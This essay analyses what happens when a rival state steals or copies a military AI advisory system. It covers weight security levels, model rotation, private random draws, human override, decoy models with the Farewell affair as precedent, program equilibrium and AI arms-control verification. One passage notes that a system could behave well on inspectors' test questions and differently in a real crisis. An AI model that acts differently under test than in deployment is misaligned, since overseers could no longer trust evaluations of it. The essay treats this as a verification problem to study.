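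Limiting how fast data can leave protects a large model's weights because they fill terabytes. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to copy a two-terabyte file. The limit barely protects the prompt, since B's rules of engagement might fit in a file that takes two seconds to send. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes a similar point about research secrets, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

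The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also argued about the drawbacks, because SL4 and SL5 make ordinary work much slower. At SL5, for example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, which for a military might happen during a crisis.

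RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and it still seems to be some years away. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to let AI companies reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in an enclave inside a single building, with no connection to outside networks. They leave open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without the government's help. They also note that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, and that chip makers' security models leave out physical attacks.

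The companies that supply the models are well short of this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a Financial Times report of December 4 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report had called state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, called for a national effort to close the gap.

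These ratings describe companies, and nobody has published one for a military network. A military can isolate a model more easily because it has no public customers, but it may need the model in several places at once. If B keeps the weights in one building, a severed cable could leave its commanders without the model's advice. Keeping copies at ten bases reduces that risk but gives A ten places to steal them from. Classification doesn't guarantee security either, since RAND counts American intelligence agencies among the victims of severe breaches.

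Good security doesn't change how B behaves in a crisis, which is an advantage for stability. The main danger is that A, unable to steal the weights, builds a surrogate and trusts it as much as it would a copy.

### Changing the model or the rules

B can also accept that A may steal a model, and replace its models often enough that the stolen one is out of use by the time A acts. Frequent changes can pressure A to act before its copy becomes outdated, and they leave B less time to test each version. If thorough testing takes 60 days and B changes models every 30, its forces will always rely on a model that nobody has finished testing.

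Elbaum wants the military to get new models early and keep updating them. The proposal would station Pentagon staff inside AI companies to learn what is coming, and would protect the updates with automated "safety floors". Such checks can catch the failures their designers thought of, but A would mostly be looking for flaws that nobody had anticipated.

Rules are the easiest part of the system for B to change, since an officer can edit a prompt in minutes. But if B secretly lowers the number of coast guard cutters it will tolerate, A may cross the new limit without knowing it. B does better to keep that limit fixed and keep replacing the software that distinguishes an invasion fleet from an exercise. A then still knows what B will fight over, but can't count on a flaw in the old software.

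B could go further by keeping three tested models and choosing one at random each morning. If A has stolen only one, it has the model in use a third of the time. If A has stolen all three, it knows what each would advise but not which one B is using, so B's protection depends on keeping each day's choice secret.

### Keeping the random draw private

Suppose a guard can defend only one of two depots each night, and an attack succeeds if it hits the undefended one. An attacker with a copy of the guard's program succeeds every time if the guard follows a fixed schedule, but only half the time if the guard tosses a fair coin in private, as in the convoy game.

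A computer's random numbers often aren't private in this sense. Many programs use a fixed formula to calculate them from a starting number, called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. An attacker who copies the program and the seed can work out every "toss" in advance and again succeeds every time. B can avoid this by drawing its random numbers from physical noise, on a device separate from the model, as late as possible.

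The odds matter too. Let the north depot be worth 3 to the attacker and the south depot 1. If the guard defends the north with probability *p*, attacking the north is worth 3(1 − *p*) and attacking the south is worth *p*. The guard does best to make these equal, which happens when *p* is 75%. The attacker's average gain depends on what it has copied:

| Guard's rule | Attacker has the program | Attacker also has the seed |
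|---|---|---|
| Always defend the north | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.5 | 2 |
| Defend the north 75% of the time | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The fair coin is worse here than always guarding the north, because it leaves the valuable depot open half the time. The 75% rule is the best of the three if the seed is safe, but it is worse than staying in the north if the seed has leaked. If the attacker has the seed with probability *q*, the 75% rule has an expected loss of 0.75(1 − *q*) + 1.5*q*, which is less than the loss of 1 from staying in the north only if *q* is below one third. B should therefore stop randomizing if it thinks *q* is higher than that.

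Researchers have studied many larger versions of this problem as security games. The attacker in those games knows the probabilities but not tonight's draw, like someone who has stolen the program without the seed. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software called ARMOR, from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to randomize vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Coast Guard later adopted a similar system for patrols in Boston harbor. Attacks on airports and harbors are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of how well the software works.

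A language model's ordinary random sampling is a poor substitute for such software because its odds come from training, and nobody chose them to protect the depots. If the model recommends the north 40% of the time, a thief can discover this by running it repeatedly, and will then attack the north for an average gain of 1.8. B should calculate the odds separately and make the draw outside the model.

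Even when B randomizes with the best possible odds, it hides only which action it will take, not the odds themselves. A can still learn from the program that B defends the north three nights in four, or that it would abandon the island in seven crises out of ten. Randomness is useful for deciding where ships, launchers and patrols go, because B gains nothing by letting A find them. It is much less useful for deciding whether to resist an invasion, because B wants A to be sure that it will.

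An erratic nuclear response would be even more dangerous. Suppose B's system has a 1% chance of ordering a launch after any ambiguous warning, and there are three such warnings a year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one launch order is about 45%, even if every warning is false. A would also have to worry about a random first strike by B, which would give A a reason to strike first. B's officers couldn't easily tell a random order from a malfunction or a forged message.

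### Leaving decisions to people

A copy of B's software doesn't include the people who approve its advice. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. Someone running a copy of the warning system could have predicted the alarm, but not Petrov's response.

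This protection is weak if officers nearly always accept the software's first suggestion. B could strengthen it by having commanders write down a decision before they see the advice and explain any change afterward. Commanders could also use information that never enters the system, such as a private conversation with the president. But people can leak too. RAND's list of attacks includes extortion and getting an agent hired, and a bribed officer might reveal the decision itself, which is more useful to A than a prediction of it.

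People are also bad at being random. When they invent a series of coin tosses, they usually switch between heads and tails too often. A guard who chose a depot by instinct might avoid spending three nights in the same place, and a patient attacker could exploit this. B should choose the guard's position by random draw, but have an officer judge what an alarm means.

Human judgment takes time. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and an officer who must decide within a few minutes of the warning can't check much. A state whose submarines would survive the attack can wait for better evidence. The most useful way to protect human decisions may therefore be to buy forces that don't have to be used quickly. Such forces also help crisis stability, and B can announce them without making them less effective, whereas decoys and private random draws depend on secrecy.

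### Decoys and the Farewell affair

RAND's measures for SL3 include honeypots, which are fake targets that attract intruders and reveal their presence. B could leave a file that looks like its military model on a server and watch for anyone who copies it. More ambitiously, B could let A steal a working model with deliberate flaws. The model might predict B's behavior well in everyday incidents but predict the wrong response to a landing at night.

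The best-known precedent began in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French called Farewell, gave French intelligence some 4,000 documents about Soviet theft of Western technology. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about them that July. The documents named more than 200 KGB officers and listed the technology that the Soviet Union still wanted. Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that in January 1982 he proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply altered versions of items on the list that would look genuine on arrival and fail later.

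According to Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, the CIA carried out the plan with the Pentagon and the FBI. Altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, a gas pipeline received flawed turbines, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The United States also passed on misleading information about stealth aircraft. Later, Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss proposed the sabotage and is the main source for it, so the claims about its success deserve some caution, although the trade magazine *Aviation Week* also reported the program.

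The famous pipeline explosion in the story is much more doubtful. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, who had also worked for the National Security Council, wrote that the CIA let the KGB steal pipeline software that later raised the pressure too high and caused an enormous explosion in Siberia. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, retold Reed's story but acknowledged that the archive had found no government documents to support it.

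Vasily Pchelintsev, the former head of the KGB in the Tyumen region, gave a different explanation in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. Pchelintsev said the only gas explosion there that year happened in April, after builders failed to weigh down a pipe in marshland. The pipe rose to the surface on a warm day, then contracted and snapped in the cold of the night, and the fire spread to a second pipe 12 meters away. Workers repaired the damage in a day. A KGB veteran has reasons to deny an American success, but the date he gave makes sabotage less plausible. Reed put the explosion in the summer. If it happened in April, the CIA had about three months after Weiss's meeting with Casey to alter the software, get the KGB to steal it and wait for engineers to install it.

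Inside Story's review of Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* adds that specialists thought such a trap would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of 1982. The CIA probably did pass flawed technology to the KGB, but that technology probably didn't blow up the pipeline.

Of Weiss's arguments, the most useful to B is that the plan would work even if Moscow discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. The same applies to copies. Suppose A's copy predicts no resistance to the original blockade, but there is a chance *r* that B planted the copy as a trap and will resist. By the same calculation as before, acting on the prediction is worth 10 − 50*r*. A 10% chance of a trap halves that value, and a 20% chance reduces it to zero. For a disarming strike, where A has far more to lose, a much smaller chance is enough to make the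 prediction worthless. B might not need to build a decoy if it can persuade A that one exists.

Farewell himself came under this kind of doubt. Weiss writes that in 1985 Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant meant to test whether France would share the documents, and dismissed the head of the French service. Weiss considers this a mistake. If Weiss is right, Mitterrand stopped trusting one of the best sources of the Cold War because the story seemed too convenient.

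A would try to check a stolen model, perhaps by comparing its answers with B's past actions or with documents from a spy. Another KGB veteran told The Moscow Times that the agency thoroughly checked its secret purchases. But a good decoy would pass those tests and give wrong answers only in situations that hadn't yet occurred. B would also have to keep the decoy away from its own forces while telling as few people as possible that it was a fake.

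Decoys can help or harm stability, depending on what they show. A decoy that makes B look firmer than it is works like a bluff and fails if A sees through it, while one that makes B look weak could lure A into a war that neither side wanted. Even a decoy that A never uses does some damage, because A will also doubt a genuine copy that shows B has no plan to attack.

### What a copy is worth to each side

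A copy is worth what A gains by using it to make better decisions. In the blockade example, a perfect copy is worth an average of 7 per crisis to A when B resists 30% of the time. It is worth 4 when B resists 10% of the time, because A averages 9 with a copy and 5 without one. Its value peaks at 8 when B resists 20% of the time, where A is least sure what to do. If B resists 95% of the time, the copy is worth only 0.5, so a state whose intentions are already obvious has less to fear from theft.

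B's loss from being copied can differ from A's gain. Suppose B loses 10 from an unopposed blockade and 40 from a fight. When B resists 30% of the time, the copy makes B lose an average of 7 more per crisis, so B should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent the theft. A measure that halved the chance of theft would be worth half as much. But when B resists 10% of the time, the copy only prevents fights, so B gains 4 on average from being copied and has no reason to protect the system. This assumes A uses the copy only to predict resistance and not to search for flaws.

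A may steal B's model for reasons other than predicting B's decisions, and gain the predictions anyway. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft of a leading model could erase years of technological advantage, so even a state with no interest in a blockade would have a strong motive to steal one. The copying campaigns of 2026 also sought capability. B therefore can't remove the motive for theft just by making its intentions clear.

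The companies that build the models also have weaker reasons to protect them than the state does. If a thief takes a model, its maker loses customers and some of its lead, but the military that built on the model may lose an advantage in a war. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that, for national security reasons, Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility. The labs are already taking some steps, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been recruiting from the CIA.

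### Revealing the threat but hiding the rest

If B hides its system perfectly, A must judge B's resolve from speeches and exercises, as states always have. That helps B if it is bluffing, but if B would fight and A doubts it, secrecy leaves the doubt in place and A may attack. The Soviet Union had this problem with Perimeter, if the system worked as some experts believe. Moscow kept it secret, so it couldn't deter American leaders who didn't know about it.

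A might take heavy secrecy as a sign of weakness, reasoning that a firm state would want to show its system. That would be risky, because a firm state also has software flaws and launcher positions to hide.

B could instead publish its retaliation rule and hide everything else. It might say that it will answer any nuclear explosion on its territory, and show that enough of its submarines would survive to do so. A can be deterred without knowing where the submarines are. But A also learns from the rule which part of the system to study, since B has to confirm that the explosion was nuclear and work out who caused it.

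For smaller provocations, if B sets a clear line, A can stop just below it. B could avoid this by publishing its odds of responding and keeping the random draws private. In the earlier example with ten levels of provocation, A gains points equal to the level if B doesn't respond and loses 20 if B does. A level *k* provocation stops being worthwhile once the chance of a response exceeds *k*/(*k* + 20), which is about 5% for a few fishing boats and 26% for level 7. If B commits to slightly higher odds at every level, A can't exploit a copy that reveals only those odds. But if the copy also contains the seed for the draws, A could provoke B whenever the draw meant B wouldn't respond.

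This policy would be harder to carry out than the arithmetic suggests. One time in twenty, B would have to use force against fishing boats that may just be lost. Few governments would let a random number decide that, and A would know it, so A might not believe the published odds. Even the simpler promise to answer a nuclear attack is open to the same doubt, because B can publish the program that contains the promise, but A can't tell from the outside whether B's forces actually run it.

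## Would it help if both sides could simulate each other?

A would have less reason to doubt B's published promise if each side could read the program that acts for the other and base its own behavior on what it read. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1980s and found that it allows cooperation that ordinary game theory rules out, but only under conditions that a stolen copy doesn't meet.

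### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B have missiles on facing coasts, and each must decide whether to pull them back. A's payoff comes first:

| | B pulls back | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| A pulls back | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A stays | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by staying, and the same goes for B. Both therefore stay and get 0, although each would get 2 if both pulled back.

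Suppose each side submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a very short program that pulls back if the other program is identical to it and stays otherwise. If A and B both submit it, they both pull back and get 2. If A submits anything else, B's program stays, and A gets 0 at best. Neither side gains by changing its program alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

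This equilibrium breaks if the programs differ by a single character. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who has worked on sturdier versions, says an extra space would be enough. So would writing "if the programs are different, stay; otherwise, pull back", which means the same thing. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a changed comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. Rival militaries that build their systems separately will never produce identical ones.

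Looking for friendly signs in the other program's code doesn't work well either. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained particular words. As he remembered it, the winner included those words and defected anyway.

### Programs that prove or predict cooperation

A program can instead look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. In the missile game, A's program would pull back only if it found a proof that B's program would pull back when facing it. If its proof system proves only true statements, nobody can trick A's program into pulling back alone.

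When two of these programs face each other, both pull back, even though each needs to prove that the other will do so first. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself.

Suppose there were a proof that both programs pull back. Each program would find it and pull back, so both would in fact pull back. The proof system can derive this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both pull back. If the limit on proof length is high enough, the programs find that proof and pull back. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out this argument for a program that meets itself.

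Proofs are feasible for programs of a few lines. But a military AI would probably contain a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a network.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that runs the other program instead of proving things about it. The simplest version would do whatever the other program does when facing it. If both sides used that version, A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and so on forever. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and copying the other program the rest of the time.

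If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations has 19 runs on average, with only a 0.6% chance of reaching 100. The last program in the chain pulls back, the one before copies it, and so on up to the real decision, so both sides always pull back. A rival that submits a program that always stays can exploit the 5%, but it averages only 0.15 (0.05 × 3) instead of 2. Lowering the probability to 1% would cut that average to 0.03 but lengthen the average chain to 99 runs. At ten seconds a run, that would take more than 16 minutes, about half the flight time of a missile between continents.

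This program responds only to what the other program does, so it doesn't matter how the other side writes its code. Oesterheld later showed that proof-based and simulating programs also cooperate with each other (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2022). So in principle, A and B wouldn't have to agree on a design.

### Many outcomes are possible, including bad ones

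Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, the usual name for a result showing that a game has a very wide range of equilibria. When programs can read each other, any average payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the missile game, that minimum is 0.

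Both sides pulling back is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both staying. Lopsided outcomes can be equilibria too. Suppose B's program pulls back half the time if A's program always does, and otherwise stays. A then averages 0.5 and B averages 2.5. A can't do better by refusing, because it would then get 0. If A's program stays whenever B's pulls back less than half the time, B can't do better either.

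The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the two sides will reach. In Chicken, each side could submit a program that yields only to a program that always stands firm. Each program would beat a timid opponent, but against each other both stand firm, and both sides get −10. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) warn that cooperation can fail in this way when several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, unless the parties coordinate on one or build in some flexibility.

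*Information Leakage Forces Cooperation* (1989), by Akihiko Matsui, gives a more encouraging result. Two players each choose a complete plan for an endlessly repeated game, and there is a small chance that one player's plan will leak to the other, who can then revise its own. Matsui found that this chance is enough to rule out equilibria that leave both players worse off than they could be. Suppose both are stuck in a damaging standoff. One player can add a clause to its plan promising to start cooperating if the rival opens with some unusual move. The clause makes no difference if the plan stays secret, but a rival who reads it has good reason to make that move.

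Here even a one-sided leak helps both players. But this result assumes that the players are patient, that the plan covers everything its owner will ever do, and that its owner follows it after the leak. A war could end the relationship before patience brought any benefit, and B would probably change a plan that it knew A had read.

### Three players and shared random numbers

A third nuclear power makes mutual simulation harder. If each of three programs simulates the other two, the number of simulations can double at every level. With a 5% chance of stopping at each step, Cooper and colleagues' formula gives only about a 5% chance that the process ever ends. They solved this by treating the simulations as rounds of an imaginary repeated game. Each program draws its round number at random, then simulates the others only at earlier rounds, so the process always finishes.

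Programs that can simulate each other can sustain essentially every outcome the folk theorem allows if they share a source of random numbers, but not if each has only its own. An example of the second case involves three pirates with 30 pieces of gold, who get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer is no help against a pirate who runs off.

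If the two honest pirates' programs share random numbers, they simulate the same history and hire lawyers together. If their random numbers are private, one program may simulate the third pirate running off while the other doesn't, so only one hires a lawyer. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no set of simulation-based programs can keep all three pirates cooperating. Allies who can punish an aggressor only by imposing sanctions together would have a similar problem. They could use a public source of random numbers to coordinate their simulations, while keeping secret the draws that decide where their ships go.

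A program can also do better by simulating more than once. In another of the paper's examples, one player can keep $3 or send it to a second player. The money doubles on the way, and the second player either returns $4 of the $6 or keeps it all. Suppose the first player's program sends the money only if the second player's program returns the $4 in a simulation. With one simulation, a second player who keeps everything a quarter of the time averages $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning the $4. If the first player's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if the $4 is returned in both, the same strategy averages only $1.69. The second player then does best by returning the $4 every time.

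### When each side sees only part of the other

Rivals would probably not show each other everything. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) tested partial transparency with eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the same payoffs as the missile game. Each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight. It cooperated if the total probability of facing a program it would cooperate with, if it knew which one it was facing, was high enough. The researchers varied this threshold, which they called caution, and the share of each program's uncertainty about its opponent that the information removed.

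Cooperation appeared suddenly as the information improved. With caution set at 80%, both sides defected in every equilibrium when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. The researchers also simulated populations in which successful programs became more common, and at 48% every population ended up cooperating. With caution at 50%, the threshold was only 14% for information about behavior and 7% for information about code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

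States that fear a surprise attack would presumably be among the most cautious, so these results suggest they would need a great deal of transparency. But the exact numbers depend on the choice of eight programs and on an unproved assumption about how long certain proofs are. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, though without a single threshold. Also, the populations could learn from many games, whereas two nuclear powers may have only one serious crisis.

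Duclaux and colleagues also proved a theorem that doesn't depend on any of these details. Suppose each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. If neither side picks its program at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, however much else the two sides reveal. In the missile game, both stay. In their testing example, A sees only how B's system answers a set of test questions, so B can build a system that behaves well on those questions and differently in a crisis. A's tests can deter this only if B's system can't distinguish them from a real crisis.

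### What changes when one side steals the copy

The results about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma assume that each side can learn about the other's program, that each program responds to what it learns, and that the program each side examines is the one that will act. The first assumption fails if A steals B's system, because B still can't see A's.

In the missile game, if the stolen program shows that B will pull back, A gets 3 by staying and only 2 by pulling back, so it stays. If the program shows that B will stay, A stays too. B's program can't punish A for this because it has no information about what A is doing. If B suspects the theft, it will therefore leave its missiles in place, and both sides will get 0, as they would if neither side could read the other's program. One-sided simulation helps in some other games, such as the one with Alice and Bobble, but the theorems about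 program equilibrium don't explain why.

If B then stole A's system as well, each side could simulate the other, but neither system would be built to respond to the other. B's model advises on blockades and has no rule for pulling back if A's model would. B's leaders might respond themselves, but A couldn't learn that from its copy of B's model. Mutual theft could also be more dangerous than theft by one side. If each copy revealed a flaw in the other side's early-warning system, both sides would have an advantage in striking first, as they do when all their missiles are in the open.

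A also can't be sure that the program it stole is the one B will use. B may have replaced it since, or planted a false one for A to steal. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't predict that stolen copies will make two rivals more stable. It is a better guide to what they might gain by opening their systems on purpose.

Even then, the last requirement conflicts with keeping people in charge. If B's president can overrule the program, showing it to A proves only what advice the president will get. If the president can't overrule it, B has handed the decision to a machine. For nuclear weapons, that would go against several governments' pledges to keep humans in control.

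### Could rivals agree to open their systems?

Each side could let the other question its system under supervision. B would keep the model on its own computers while A's inspectors put scenarios to it, and then the two sides would switch roles. B could limit the number of questions, but limiting the subjects would matter more. If B resists at some level on the earlier ten-level scale of provocations, A's inspectors can find that level with four yes-or-no questions by halving the remaining range each time. B would probably want to allow questions about whether its system ever recommends a nuclear first strike, but not about how many coast guard cutters B would tolerate.

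Nuclear weapons inspectors have an easier job. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, a physical test that experts on both sides could check.

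Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to verify whether an advanced model will recommend catastrophic escalation. Suppose B's model would recommend it in 1% of scenarios. A test of 100 randomly chosen scenarios would miss this 37% of the time, even if the model behaved in the test exactly as it would in a crisis.

B could also pass the test and install a different model the next day. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown's CSET, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes using a cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, to detect this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Inspectors could record the hash of the model they tested and compare it with the hash of the installed model at their next visit. They could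 also install a device that regularly computes and broadcasts the hash.

Mittelsteadt borrows a verification standard from the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze, who held that inspectors should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Annual visits would fall far short of that standard because B can swap a model in minutes, but a broadcasting device might come close.

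A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that B's commanders use it. B's prompt matters too, so the hash would have to cover the rules of engagement it contains, and B would need a new inspection whenever it changed them. If B installed new models within 30 days of their release, as the Pentagon intends to, inspectors might have to start again with every release.

The hash could also help A if it had already stolen B's model. A could compare its copy's hash with B's to learn whether the copy was genuine and still in use, which would remove the doubt that decoys and frequent updates are meant to create. B could prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before computing the hash, and letting inspectors use that number only on equipment that stays in the inspection room.

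Mittelsteadt's other proposals concern who or what controls a weapon. Inspectors would examine only certain parts of a drone, such as the software that releases its weapons, and trace where its commands come from. If the commands come from a part that is closed to inspection, the inspectors must assume that an AI could be giving them. Inspectors could also look for AI chips. This would reveal less about the design, but ordinary processors can run AI too, usually more slowly. These checks could support a promise to keep people in control, but they wouldn't show what a decision system would advise.

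B could apply the same idea to its retaliation rule, the part of the system it most wants A to believe. It could open the software that contains the rule to A's inspectors, let them record its hash, and keep everything else closed. But the rule depends on information from the closed parts. If the rule is to retaliate once B's sensors confirm a nuclear explosion, A still has to trust that the sensor software would confirm one. And if a president can overrule the system, A has the same doubt as before about whether B would retaliate.

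### When inspection reveals weaknesses

A state might refuse inspection even if inspection would prevent a war. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted from earlier research, state A offers state B part of a disputed territory without knowing whether B's army is strong or weak. If A thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong B fights. Inspectors could prevent the war by measuring B's strength, but they would also see B's weak point.

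Suppose B's weak point is in one of two places, and A gains 5 from a surprise attack that hits the right place but loses 8 from one that hits the wrong place. Without inspectors, A would have to guess and would lose 1.5 on average, so it doesn't launch a surprise attack. With inspectors, A would know where to strike and gain 5. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if B's army is strong, the two sides go to war.

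Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security is why arms control is so rare. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their argument to AI and adds a lesson from the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also chances to spy. The two sides didn't agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

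Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a scientist. Opponents of an agreement can treat any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified, and demand more access. More access makes the other side more afraid of spying, so that side shows less, which leaves more uncertainty. Better AI analysis doesn't necessarily help, because a tool that detects cheating can also extract secrets from the data inspectors collect.

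Daley proposes designing inspections to answer the agreed question and reveal as little else as possible, while letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. Recent research has reduced the extra information revealed in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this doesn't show the method would hold up against a hostile state. Daley is writing about monitoring how states train AI. Inspecting a decision system is harder because the answer itself can be the secret. If A's inspectors learn that B won't fire on four cutters, they learn both that B isn't eager for war and how many cutters A can send without drawing fire.

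DiGiovanni and Clifton offer a different solution, conditional disclosure. In a simplified version, B's program reveals private information only if A's program reveals its own and carries out its side of the bargain, here by accepting a fair split and not exploiting B's weak point. They proved that with such programs, the players can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium, even where ordinary disclosure fails.

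One problem is that A might read B's secrets from the code of B's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both programs in a sealed computer, where they could inspect each other but not act outside it. The copies would report only the agreed decisions and disclosures, and the computer would erase its contents if either copy tried to send out anything the other side's program had refused to reveal. But A and B would have to trust this computer, and each would need proof that the other's forces would act on what the copies reported. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system is transparent and committed enough to do this.

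Scientists from rival states could start by testing these methods together before their governments negotiate. A group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks this is a useful model but far too slow for AI, and proposes short rounds of testing that participants can revise as they go. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states agree on which parts of a military system to share, such as the weights, code, training data or logs. For B, the weights would be among the riskiest to share, because they would give A the copy it might otherwise have to steal.

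States can also share a safeguard without opening anything to inspection. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks, now called permissive action links, that prevent anyone without the right code from arming them. American officials let the Soviet Union know about the idea but kept the designs secret. They hoped the Soviets would do something similar, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, though it is hard to know how much the American example contributed.

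In the same way, A could tell B how it stops its own AI from treating a single faulty sensor as an attack. B could use the idea without trusting A or showing A its model. This might prevent an accidental war, but A wouldn't learn from it whether B would fight for the island.
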